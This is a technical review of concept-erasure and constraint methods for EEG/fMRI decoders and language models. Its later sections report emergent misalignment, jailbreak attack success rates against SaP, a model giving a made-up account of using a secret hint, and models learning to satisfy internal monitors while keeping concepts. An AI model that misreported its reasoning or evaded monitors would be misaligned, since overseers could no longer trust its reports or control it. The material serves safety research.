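In a permuted-label control, the developer shuffles the labels among the recordings, retrains the probe and tests it again. The shuffled labels carry no information about the vectors, so the probe should do no better than chance. If it scores above the assumed chance level, there is a flaw in the set-up. For example, the classes may be unequal in size, or the developer may have picked the best of many probes by test score.

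One shuffle gives only one value, so the control needs many. If b out of N shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

With 19 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.05, however well the probe does with the real labels. With 999, it can reach 0.001.

Labels for traits need to be shuffled by person, so that all of one person's recordings keep the same label. Suppose ten of 20 volunteers are ill, and recordings from all 20 appear in both the training and the test data. A probe that recognises the volunteers can predict illness perfectly without detecting any sign of disease. Shuffling the labels by recording lowers the probe's accuracy to 50%, which makes it seem that the original probe detected illness. Shuffling them by person leaves accuracy near 100%, which shows that the probe relies on identity. The developer has to test the probe on new people to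 find out whether the vectors carry signs of the illness itself.

### An audit of EEG decoders

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, July 2026) is an audit that applies new probes and permuted labels to brain data. The privacy part uses SEED-IV, a public set of EEG recordings from 15 people in three sessions. Bindra described each stretch of EEG with 310 numbers, one for each of five frequency bands at each of 62 electrodes, and trained an encoder to recognise four emotions from them. Bindra then trained probes to identify the person from the encoder's vectors, using the first two sessions for training and the third for testing. A random split would have made identification easier by putting neighbouring stretches of the same session in both the training and test sets.

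The encoder had learned to recognise emotions, but its vectors also contained information about the person's identity. A linear probe identified the person from these vectors in 48.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for guessing. With permuted labels, all four types of probe scored between 6.6% and 6.7%.

To reduce this leakage, Bindra tried projecting out up to 12 directions that distinguish the people and tried adding random noise to the vectors. The table shows the leakage that remained at the strongest settings, calculated from the reported reductions.

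| Probe | Original vectors | 12 directions removed | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48% | 30% | 34% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% | 26% | 28% |
| Random forest | 37% | 34% | 30% |
| Small neural network | 43% | 32% | 31% |

Every probe stayed far above chance. The projection barely affected the random forest, which became the most accurate of the four. An auditor with only a linear probe would have reported a fall of 18 points, while the highest score fell by 14. Part of the reason may be that the averages of 15 people can differ along as many as 14 directions, so removing 12 can leave two that even a linear probe can use. The projection at least didn't reduce accuracy on emotions.

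The numbers are rough because they come from only three training runs, and the linear probe's reduction varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Three runs can't produce a one-sided p-value below 0.125 in the test that Bindra used, and the paper treats the privacy results as descriptive. The random forest and the neural network trained on only 6,000 examples, compared with 25,245 for the linear probe, so their results may understate what an attacker could recover. The audit tests only identity among known people, not semantic or untrained concepts.

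### Certificates that passed while accuracy fell

The audit takes its title from an experiment on robustness certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about how far a model's output can move when its input changes slightly. The data came from BCI Competition IV 2a, in which nine people imagined four kinds of movement. The main decoder was EEGNet, a small convolutional network. If m(x) is its list of scores for the four movements, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε, the certificate guarantees that

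‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ Lε

Here L is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, calculated by multiplying the limits for each layer. The check passed for every person at every value of ε. Bindra then attacked the decoder with projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for a small disturbance that causes errors. At ε = 0.25, average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

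Both results are correct, because the certificate limits how far the score vector can move but doesn't guarantee the right answer. Suppose L is 10 and ε is 0.25, so the vector may move by 2.5, and the correct movement's score is 1 higher than its nearest rival's. Lowering the correct score by 0.5 and raising the rival's by 0.5 removes the lead, but moves the vector by only 0.71. To guarantee the answer, the lead would have to exceed √2 · Lε, or about 3.5. In the audit, no answer met this condition at any ε above zero. Bindra acknowledges that a tighter estimate of L might narrow the gap between the actual leads and the required one.

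Two classical decoders lost 33.5 and 24.4 points under the same attack, which shows that they are fragile too. Neither had a certificate, so their results don't support the paper's conclusion that the verification gap is independent of the architecture.

The paper borrows several terms from AI alignment. It calls the certificate's failure an analogue of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Bindra says that EEG decoders aren't strategic agents, so the experiment provides no evidence of deception.

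The certificate also doesn't cover concepts, so a decoder could satisfy it and still reveal identity in every vector. LEACE's proof is similarly narrow, so a developer who cites it should state its exact condition next to the probe results.

### Changing the concept and watching the output

A probe shows whether a concept is recoverable, but not whether the decoder uses it. To test that, the developer takes a vector e and changes only the prohibited concept to make e′. In the toy space, (2, 1, 2) becomes (2, 1, 0). The developer runs both vectors through the constraint and the generator with the same random seed, and a judge compares the texts. If the texts differ systematically, the decoder still uses the concept.

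Two comparisons help interpret the result. Moving e by the same distance in random directions shows how much any change of that size disturbs the text. Making the original change after the constraint, just before the generator, shows whether the generator responds to this direction at all. If it doesn't, identical texts in the main test don't show whether the constraint holds. The changed vectors should also stay within the range of real ones, because a generator can behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

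This test catches the earlier decoder that mixed illness with occupation in a single letter, which no probe could detect.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, made a similar change to SemKey, an EEG-to-text decoder. SemKey predicts a sentence's sentiment, topic, length and predictability from EEG and writes these predictions into a prompt. A frozen language model then generates text from the prompt and the EEG vectors. When the team replaced the predictions with their opposites, the sentiment of the output also reversed, so the language model evidently uses the written labels. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also picks up sentiment from the EEG vectors, which it receives separately. Someone who wanted to prohibit sentiment would have to test both sources, because the model might still get sentiment from the vectors after the label is deleted.

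If the text doesn't change, the developer may have moved the vector in the wrong direction. The generator could also respond to a nonlinear combination of coordinates that no single direction captures. Trying several directions, including some fitted to the decoder's own vectors, makes a negative result more convincing.

### Fluent output from random input

The generative prior, which is what the generator adds by itself, makes the output harder to interpret. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) showed the size of this problem by training and testing decoders on random numbers as well as EEG. The scores were about the same for every combination of training and test data.

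Teacher forcing hid this in many earlier evaluations. The evaluator gives the model the correct preceding words at every step, so after "The sailor's forehead is hot because he has a", a language model can guess "fever" without any brain signal. Teacher forcing at least tripled the scores. Without it, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still need teacher forcing to produce anything worth scoring. A test for a prohibited concept has to avoid teacher forcing, because the words the evaluator provides may supply the concept.

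Removing teacher forcing doesn't remove a decoder's prior over text. Wang and colleagues compared SemKey with GLIM, an earlier decoder that also runs without teacher forcing, on EEG from 30 people reading sentences. When they replaced the EEG with Gaussian noise, GLIM still wrote fluent sentences, many of them beginning with "He was", while SemKey produced gibberish such as a long row of Ws. SemKey's text matched the right sentence out of four in 50.5% of trials with real EEG and in 25% with noise, which is the chance rate.

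The team concludes that SemKey depends strictly on the brain signal, but their own intermediate results suggest more caution. For a sentence about the writer Aldous Huxley, a mixture with 75% noise was decoded as "Jeremy Schwartzman is an American actor." Even with no added noise, SemKey's output described a nonexistent politician and actress, Nicola Carvinsky. The prior clearly contributes to these sentences. Pure noise may produce gibberish because it differs so much from EEG that it breaks the text generation. If so, the gibberish doesn't show what the generator adds when the signal is weak but genuine.

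A generator can introduce a sensitive topic this way. In *BrainBits*, a volunteer heard a story about two people who had both gone to college and moved to Florida. When the researchers compressed the brain activity to a single dimension, the decoder produced a narrator who "ran to the bathroom and threw up". One dimension can hardly specify vomiting, so the language model presumably supplied it. If the output rule prohibited mentions of illness, this sentence would break it even though the volunteer heard nothing about illness. Erasing illness from the vector might not have prevented the sentence.

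The part of the decoder before the generator can itself be strongly biased. In *MoRE-Brain*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave random fMRI data to MindEye2, a rival image decoder. Before any image was generated, its predicted embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the CLIP embeddings of the true pictures. Wei and colleagues hypothesize that MindEye2 has learned to predict plausible CLIP embeddings for any input.

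A simpler mechanism could produce the same number. Suppose every picture's embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.8 and an individual part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. A decoder that ignored the brain data and always predicted the shared part would have a cosine of 0.8 with every picture, including pictures of a prohibited concept. A rule that blocks any vector with a cosine above 0.7 to that concept would block all of this decoder's predictions. Subtracting the average embedding before computing cosines would remove the shared part and, with it, the false appearance of success.

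### Telling decoded concepts from added ones

To separate the brain's contribution from the prior, the developer needs a random-input baseline, meaning the decoder's result when the input contains no information about the stimulus. There are several ways to compute it:

- *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) trains the decoder as usual and then tests it on noise with the same scale and variance as the MEG data. This shows what the finished decoder produces without a signal.
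- *BrainBits* trains its compressed version of the decoder on noise as well, which shows how far a system can get by learning what the stimuli are usually like.
- A developer can also shuffle real recordings, which keeps the properties of brain data and breaks only the match with the stimulus.

For a prohibited concept, shuffled recordings should come from other topics, because a recording about illness would still carry illness after the shuffle.

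The next step is to count how often the output mentions the concept. In the invented results below, each rate comes from 100 outputs. The probe classifies recordings as about illness or not, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Illness recordings | Other recordings | Noise | Best probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | The generator adds illness by itself |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 75% | Illness still gets through from the brain |
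| 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | The vector carries illness, but the text doesn't mention it |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | No sign of illness, as expected after removal |

People who look only at the text will misinterpret the first and third rows. In the first, the constraint on the vector may be working perfectly, and the developer needs an output filter or a different generator. In the third, the text shows no sign of the illness, but anyone who obtains the vectors can recover it.

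Even the last row needs a further check, because a decoder that has stopped working also never mentions illness, and its probes may also score at chance. The same recordings should still produce permitted concepts, such as the weather or a person's occupation, more often than noise does. An empty output is also ambiguous, since a filter, a confidence threshold or a vector that the generator can't interpret would all produce it.

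Another control uses text instead of brain recordings, so it also works for untrained concepts. The developer embeds "The sailor has a fever" and "The sailor has a ticket", applies the constraint to both vectors, and gives the results to the generator. If the first vector produces more mentions of illness than the second, the constraint fails even on clean embeddings. Passing this control is weaker evidence, because vectors predicted from the brain may encode the concept in a different direction.

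### Concepts without recordings

To test the constraint on a concept that was not used in training, the developer needs held-out concepts as stand-ins, as in the eraser test described earlier. The developer can run the probes, the changes to the vector and the generator controls on these stand-ins.

A handful of successes proves little. If the constraint holds for all n concepts tested, and they are a random sample of some larger group, the highest failure rate in that group that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level is

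1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 63% for three concepts, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. No brain-decoding study described here held out more than a few dozen categories, and none tested a prohibition. The calculation also covers only concepts similar to those in the sample.

### The cost to permitted decoding

A constraint that sets every vector to zero would pass all the probe tests. The developer therefore also has to measure how well the decoder handles permitted concepts with and without the constraint, using the same test recordings.

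Two methods are hard to compare from a single pair of scores each, one for the permitted task and one for the prohibited concept, because one method may remove more of the concept while the other preserves more of the rest. Akbari and colleagues measure both scores after every erasure step and plot accuracy on the permitted task against the best probe's accuracy on the prohibited concept. The curves show which method keeps more useful information at equal leakage and where further erasure starts to sharply reduce accuracy on the permitted task.

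How much accuracy erasure sacrifices on the permitted task depends on the representation as well as the concept. With embeddings from a DeepSeek model and labels for the permitted task, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to near chance while losing only a little accuracy on people's professions. It lost more with BERT's embeddings. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, perfect erasure must still reduce accuracy on profession, as it did with illness and hospitals. The trade-off also worsened when the team skewed the data used for erasure, for example by taking 80% of the happy posts from one racial group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. Balanced recordings could therefore reduce the accuracy lost to a constraint.

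For brain decoders, raw scores can hide most of the damage. *BrainBits* found that BrainDiffuser's average CLIP cosine was about 0.48 with random input and 0.88 when the generator received the true embeddings. The useful range is therefore only 0.40 wide, and a fairer score is

(score − random baseline) / (ceiling − random baseline)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 is a tenth of the whole range and an eighth of the decoder's gain over random input, though it is only 5% of 0.80.

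Overall accuracy can also obscure damage to a few permitted concepts. If 2% of permitted sentences mention a hospital, and their accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for the permitted concepts closest to the prohibited one. The developer should also use more than one measure. When Bindra trained an EEG encoder to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, the point-by-point error fell in all nine people, but the error in the frequency spectrum rose. Adding a term for the spectrum to the training objective reversed the pattern. A laboratory that measured only one of these errors could have missed an increase in the other.

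### A linear probe at 6% and a nonlinear probe at 30%

Suppose a laboratory erases subject identity from a decoder's vectors and tests the result on 1,000 new recordings, 50 from each of 20 subjects. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. A new linear probe identifies the subject in 6% of recordings, and a new nonlinear probe in 30%.

The linear result is compatible with chance. Someone guessing on 1,000 independent recordings would get 60 or more right about 9% of the time. With 10,000 recordings, the same 6% would be clearly above chance, so the laboratory has to publish the number of recordings with the percentage. Recordings from one session resemble each other, which makes chance scores vary more than this calculation assumes. Permuting the labels in whole blocks of recordings would give a more realistic range of chance scores.

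The nonlinear result is six times the chance level. If the permuted-label control stays near 5%, an attacker can still recover identity from the vectors, so the constraint breaks the recoverability rule. An attacker could do better with several recordings known to come from the same person. If the probe's errors were independent and evenly spread over the other 19 subjects, taking its most frequent answer over ten recordings would identify the person about 72% of the time.

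The laboratory can claim that its linear probe didn't reliably detect identity in these recordings. It can claim that the erasure reduced detection only if it also reports both probes' scores from before the erasure. The nonlinear probe's score would have halved if it was 60% before the erasure, but wouldn't have changed if it was already 30%.

Given these scores, the laboratory cannot claim that it removed identity, that the vectors are anonymous, or that no classifier can recognise the subjects. The scores also do not show that the generator uses identity. Showing that would require changing identity in the vectors and checking whether the text changes. If the nonlinear probe had also scored about 5%, the laboratory could have claimed at most that neither probe, with this amount of training data, could identify these 20 people.

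## What carries over to language models

Some newer methods for language models work with the model's internal vectors, called activations, and don't seem to have been applied to brain decoders yet. The most relevant one is for a developer who wants to keep a concept from influencing a model but has no examples of the situation in which that concept would do harm. This resembles the problem of untrained concepts.

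### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Developers adapt a pretrained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The model may learn more than they intended. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also began to give harmful answers, such as recommending self-harm, to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Developers can fix it by adding examples of good answers to the training data, but only if they have noticed the problem, and tests would not reveal it in a model that behaves badly only in use.

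Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for such cases. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) works as follows:

1. Collect activations from the fine-tuning data, or from a fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts.
2. Search these activations for directions that might represent concepts. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them, which tends to make each direction easier to interpret.
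3. Have a person examine the text that activates each direction and mark the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
4. Fine-tune the model while projecting the marked directions out of its activations.
5. Run the finished model without the projection.

The last step works because of how the projection affects learning. Let the columns of V be the marked directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. During fine-tuning, each activation h becomes

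h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h

Later layers receive only h′, so the gradient of the loss L with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

This gradient has no component along the marked directions, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening the unwanted concept there. After the developers remove the projection, the activations along V should be close to the original model's, though changes in earlier layers can still shift them as a side effect.

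Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for poor security, and the model writes insecure code once their sum reaches 2. Ordinary training starts at (0, 0), raises both coordinates equally and stops at (1, 1). The harmfulness coordinate also affects the model's answers to other questions. If the developers project out harmfulness during training, only the second coordinate can lower the loss, and training stops at (0, 2). The code is as insecure as before, but harmfulness stays at 0 even after they remove the projection.

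The result depends on which direction the developers project out. If they choose (0.8, −0.6), whose cosine with the harmfulness direction is 0.8, training stops at about (0.86, 1.14), and the model is almost as harmful as it would be without CAFT.

### Three tasks

Casademunt and colleagues first tried CAFT on emergent misalignment in two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned both on insecure code, then scored how vulnerable the models' code was and how harmful their answers to general questions were. Some of the directions they marked responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. They report that CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without degrading performance on the training task. Principal components worked better here than the autoencoder, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen and sixfold for Mistral.

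A constraint could reduce misalignment just by making the model learn less. To check this, the team also fine-tuned models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of code vulnerability. The team also tested the human judgement in step 3. Directions chosen by interpretation reduced misalignment more than random directions or the top-ranked ones.

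The other two tasks were multiple-choice tests with a misleading pattern in every training example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically, but in training the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype for the profession in the sentence. In the other, the model saw two questions at once, on topics such as sports, sentiment or grammar, and had to learn to ignore one of them. The test data reversed the pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of questions because the models had learned the misleading pattern. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and the autoencoder worked better than principal components on these tasks.

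The better tool therefore depended on the task, and a developer without examples from the target situation can't test both to see which works better there. A tenfold reduction also leaves a tenth of the misaligned answers, so it would not meet a requirement to eliminate them.

### What CAFT needs in place of examples

CAFT needs no examples of the harmful situation because the unwanted concept shows up in the model's activations on other text. While learning to write insecure code, a model apparently represents something like violence or illegality, and a person can recognise this without seeing a harmful answer.

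That person has to know what to look for, and the tool has to separate the concept from others. CAFT failed on a pair of question types that tested subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because directions for such closely related grammatical ideas were hard to isolate. Interpreting the directions takes a lot of work. Automated descriptions reduced this work but were not as good as human ones. Developers also need full access to the model to read its activations and change them during training.

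Casademunt and colleagues call CAFT a proof of concept, and they expect training on demonstrations of good behaviour to work better where those exist. All three of their tasks were easy to evaluate, so CAFT hasn't been tested on the hidden misbehaviour that motivates it. CAFT also doesn't determine what the model learns instead. The model may express the blocked concept through directions that nobody marked, or learn a different unwanted behaviour.

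A brain decoder would gain less from CAFT. Take the ridge decoder described earlier, whose prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of the training targets yᵢ with weights mᵢ. If engineers project a direction d of length 1 out of every target before training, the new prediction is

Σ mᵢ(I − ddᵀ)yᵢ = (I − ddᵀ)ŷ

Projecting d out of the finished prediction would give exactly the same result, so blocking the concept during training adds nothing. A deep encoder could behave differently, but it usually starts from random weights. If the projection is removed from a language model, the model falls back on its behaviour before fine-tuning, which its developers have had a chance to test. A new brain encoder has no earlier behaviour, so engineers would do better to leave the projection in place.

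### Several limits at once

CAFT removes whole directions. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead limit how strongly a model may express certain combinations of features. Their method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), defines a safe region in the space of internal vectors. A polytope is a region with flat sides, called facets, and each facet is one inequality:

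φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

Here f is a list of features that a small added network, the concept encoder, computes from the model's activation h. A penalty during training keeps most of these features at zero. For facet k, φₖ holds the weights and ξₖ is the threshold.

The training data are texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Training adjusts the facets so that safe texts satisfy every inequality and each unsafe text violates at least one. The language model itself doesn't change. While it generates an answer, the software checks before each word whether the activation lies inside the polytope. If the activation lies outside, the software looks for the smallest change that brings it back inside, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. A few steps of an approximate search were enough to improve safety.

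A polytope can express rules that a list of separate concepts can't. Suppose feature 1 stands for "hospital" and feature 2 for "being treated", and the limits are f₁ ≤ 1, f₂ ≤ 1 and f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1.5. The features (0.9, 0.9) satisfy the first two limits but break the third, because they add up to 1.8. Lowering the first feature to 0.6 is enough to fix this. But the features (1, 0.5) already satisfy all three limits, so they pass unchanged, and a probe could still read both concepts from them. This kind of polytope can therefore help with an output rule, but it doesn't satisfy a recoverability rule.

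Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, using nine attack methods that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective methods, then tested it on all nine.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
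| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The averages mix familiar attacks with new ones, so they don't show how well SaP handles the new ones alone. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but Chen and colleagues observed that Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack when SaP was active. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this. An incoherent answer is presumably a failed attack, so part of the improvement may come from broken output.

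Another comparison suggests that the polytope is too strict for Ministral. Using it to reject requests outright lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%, so it must have classified many harmless exam questions as unsafe. Correcting the activations instead did far less damage.

They also trained an ordinary neural network to separate safe from unsafe text and used it in place of the polytope. For Llama2, the network classified 97.3% of texts correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But the network gave weaker protection when they used it to correct activations, so a more accurate probe is not necessarily a better constraint.

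The facets received no information about types of harm, but some specialised anyway. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. Without the concept encoder, a single facet was strongly related to eight of the 14 types of harm in the test data. Engineers could fit a polytope to a brain decoder's vectors too, but they would need labelled recordings, or labelled text if the decoder's vectors are similar enough to those from text.

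### Reading activations through sixteen concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a bottleneck to read a language model's activations, without changing the model or using brain data. The method resembles CorText, which lets a user ask questions about an fMRI recording, but here the user asks about the internal state of Llama 3.1.

An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned concept directions and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores. The decoder, a second copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, receives these 16 concepts for each token (a word or word fragment), along with a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?". The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for answering many questions.

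The first stage of training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama processes the first 32, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16 of those, and the decoder has to predict the final 16 tokens of the passage. The encoder and decoder both learn from 72 million tokens this way. The decoder then learns to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about its user, such as whether the user is married. An automated system describes each concept based on the text that activates it.

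The researchers tested whether the decoder can report things that Llama doesn't. They asked Llama for prime numbers it could not produce unaided, such as the 9,950th, and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually responded with a made-up account of a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often than Llama did, especially when it could read the full activations. In another test, the researchers disguised requests for dangerous instructions as part of a dream. The decoder identified the danger from 16 concepts in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%.

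Readers can partly check the decoder's answer against the 16 concepts. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety. Asked about these refusals, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept described as relating to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. Huang and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence that Llama represents legal concerns, but acknowledge that it's hard to test directly why Llama refuses a request.

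The sparse list still has the weaknesses of other bottlenecks. For gender, one of the user attributes, the relevant concepts in an example with a male user had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Deleting every concept whose description mentions gender would leave these two in place. The list also has a lot of room for hidden information, because choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token, even without counting how strongly each concept is active.

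The list can also miss things. For one type of disguised request, the decoder detected the danger more than three times as often when the researchers removed the bottleneck. The model may still represent a concept that isn't among the 16. As with a shortened candidate list, deleting a concept from the list leaves the underlying activations unchanged. The method can therefore help find or monitor a concept, but removing it from the model requires something else.

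### How brain decoders differ

Developers can read every activation of a language model they run themselves. They can do the same with the artificial network in a brain decoder, but the concepts start in a brain, which the sensors record only partially and with noise. If a probe finds no trace of the concept of malaria in an MEG decoder's vectors, the sensors may have missed the signal, and a better scanner could pick it up. A probe on a language model doesn't have this problem because it receives the exact activations.

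The difference in the amount of data is just as large. The 72 million tokens in the last example are more than ten times the five million words in the 723-participant dataset, and far more web text is available. A language model can write 1,000 sentences about malaria in minutes, while recording people reading them would take hours in a scanner. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training AI systems on brain data but calls the data heterogeneous and expensive.

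Implants also have to learn each patient's signals. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes this calibration as a bottleneck that pretraining on recordings from many people should ease. It also notes that implants use small models because the devices have little power and must respond quickly, which favours simple constraints. Projecting one direction out of a 1,536-dimensional vector takes about 3,000 multiplications, while comparing one of Llama's activations with 32,768 concepts takes about 134 million.

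Interventions are also easier in language models. To test their decoder, Huang and colleagues added vectors for 58 concepts to Llama's activations, one at a time, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. They could repeat this on the same input as often as they liked. Experimenters can't add the concept "malaria" to a volunteer's brain activity this way. They can show her a picture of a mosquito, but that evokes many other concepts. With a brain decoder, they can make precise changes only after the recording, in the artificial part of the system.

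A frozen brain decoder or language model can't adapt to a constraint, but further training can teach it to get around one. Models trained against an internal monitor may learn to satisfy the monitor while keeping the concept. A brain decoder can learn to do the same if its encoder trains against a probe, as in adversarial training. The person wearing the decoder can also adapt, as T12 did when she remembered arrows as images instead of words. A language model has no such independent source of signals, but developers often fine-tune it again after release, and the constraint needs retesting each time.

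Methods for language models carry over most easily when they act on a vector inside the artificial network. They carry over poorly when they require examples of any given concept on demand or experiments that insert a concept at its source.

### Brain data as a guide for AI concepts

Some researchers propose a transfer in the opposite direction, using human brain data to help determine which concepts an AI system holds, or at least how people define and detect those concepts.

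The post *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain Part 1* argues that a lie detector for AI needs a definition of belief in terms of internal processes. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, and behaviour alone can't settle what a system believes. Humans are the best subjects for testing such a definition because they can report what they believe, and an experimenter can ask them to lie.

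The post proposes starting with contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a linear classifier on a language model's activations for pairs of statements and their negations. The method finds a direction that separates true from false statements, and its answers stayed accurate even when the model's own output was false. It is unknown whether this direction represents anything like a belief. The proposed experiment would look for a similar direction in fMRI data from people judging statements. If people could hide this direction by thinking about something else while lying, that would be a reason to worry that an AI system could do the same. The post also argues that people should check that an interpretability method works on humans before relying on it for very capable AI. The post reports no results. The main limitation it notes is that the method reaches beliefs only through language,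 while people also form beliefs without language.

Others want to use brain data in training. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, list this among several proposals for applying neuroscience to AI safety. Bringing an AI system's representations closer to human ones might help it learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations. They warn against copying everything about the brain, since people wage war and have systematic biases, and recommend selecting only useful properties such as robust perception and cooperation.

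Donoso argues that text and ratings contain only what people express, while brain data may also contain the processes behind it. For example, human ratings of a chatbot's answers may capture only part of how people value them. Donoso therefore suggests adding brain signals to the reinforcement learning that now relies on ratings, and to training on step-by-step reasoning. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

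The Foresight Institute is looking to fund projects that fine-tune models to match brain activations. One of its fellows, Ninon Lizé Masclef, is building a "Neuro-Alignment Gauge", which the institute describes as a safety test that measures the distance between AI and human imagination.

Training language models on brain data would bring back the privacy problem that decoder constraints are meant to solve. Donoso values brain data because they contain information that people haven't expressed, which could include an illness or a private opinion. A model trained on such recordings may learn these too, so anyone who collects the recordings for training would also need rules about which concepts may be used.

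### Removing harm without human-like concepts

*Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment* makes a similar case for brain data, and a reader raises the main objection in a comment. Developers who want to prevent a behaviour can define it by its effects. On this view, deception means regularly causing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. Developers could then look for the internal operations that produce such behaviour and change them, without asking whether those operations resemble human lying.

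The comment describes a language model that answers a question correctly in one context and falsely in another. The model might be lying in the human sense, or the context might have led it to play a character who gives false answers. A detector based on human brains could miss the second case, where the answers are just as false but no contrary belief is involved. A definition based on behaviour covers both. The commenter isn't sure how convincing the argument is, but finds it hard to see why human-derived definitions would be necessary.

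CAFT offers some support for this reply. Its directions came from the models' own activations, and removing those directions reduced harmful answers without any brain data. The method still relied on human concepts, because the people who marked the directions had to recognise violence or secrets in the text, but they could do this with ordinary judgement and didn't need a neural definition of either.

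The reply is weaker when the harmful behaviour doesn't appear in tests, because developers can't trace the causes of a deception they have never observed. A definition of lying based on internal processes might be useful in that case. Advocates would still have to show that a definition validated in brains also identifies deception in a language model, which no study described here has tested.

### What similarity scores miss

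Projects that match AI systems to brains usually measure success with a similarity score. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) explains how the common scores work. Researchers present the same N stimuli to both systems, compute the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and compare the resulting N-by-N tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) both work this way.

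The invented example below shows what such a comparison leaves out. Two systems, A and B, each have two units and respond to three sentences.

| Sentence mentions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| A fever | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A ticket | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both systems have the same distances between sentences, about 1.41 between "fever" and "ticket" and 1 for the other two pairs, so RSA gives a perfect score. But in A, the first unit responds only to fevers, so switching it off removes the fever and leaves the ticket intact. In B, switching off the first unit makes fever and ticket indistinguishable. An engineer who found the fever unit in A and trusted the RSA score enough to switch off the same unit in B would damage B without removing the concept.

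*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half the networks had an extra loss term that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of the digits. The table gives averages over 20 networks of each kind, with similarity measured against the ordinary networks.

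| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA and CKA didn't detect the change, and neither did Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of responses to fit the other. The third row shows the team's own measure, which treats each unit as a point, places units with similar responses close together, and compares the resulting shapes. Its fall was partly to be expected, since the extra loss term was designed to cluster the units. The results on blurred digits are more independent evidence that the networks differ, though the gap is small. The clustered networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit.

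Brain recordings gave a similar result. In data from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the scores close to their maximum. Most measures also stayed high whether the neurons came from across the population or from a few tight groups. One exception was a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 on one dataset. Bertram and colleagues conclude that similarity scores still show how well researchers can read information out of a population, but not how the population is organised. They don't claim that their own measure finds the circuits that cause a behaviour.

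One response is to combine several measures because, as *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) argues, each captures only one aspect of a representation. But *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* points out that these measures have no independent standard for a good score. It therefore tests them on vowels, whose acoustic arrangement researchers can compute directly from speech recordings, but no comparable reference exists for the concept of deception.

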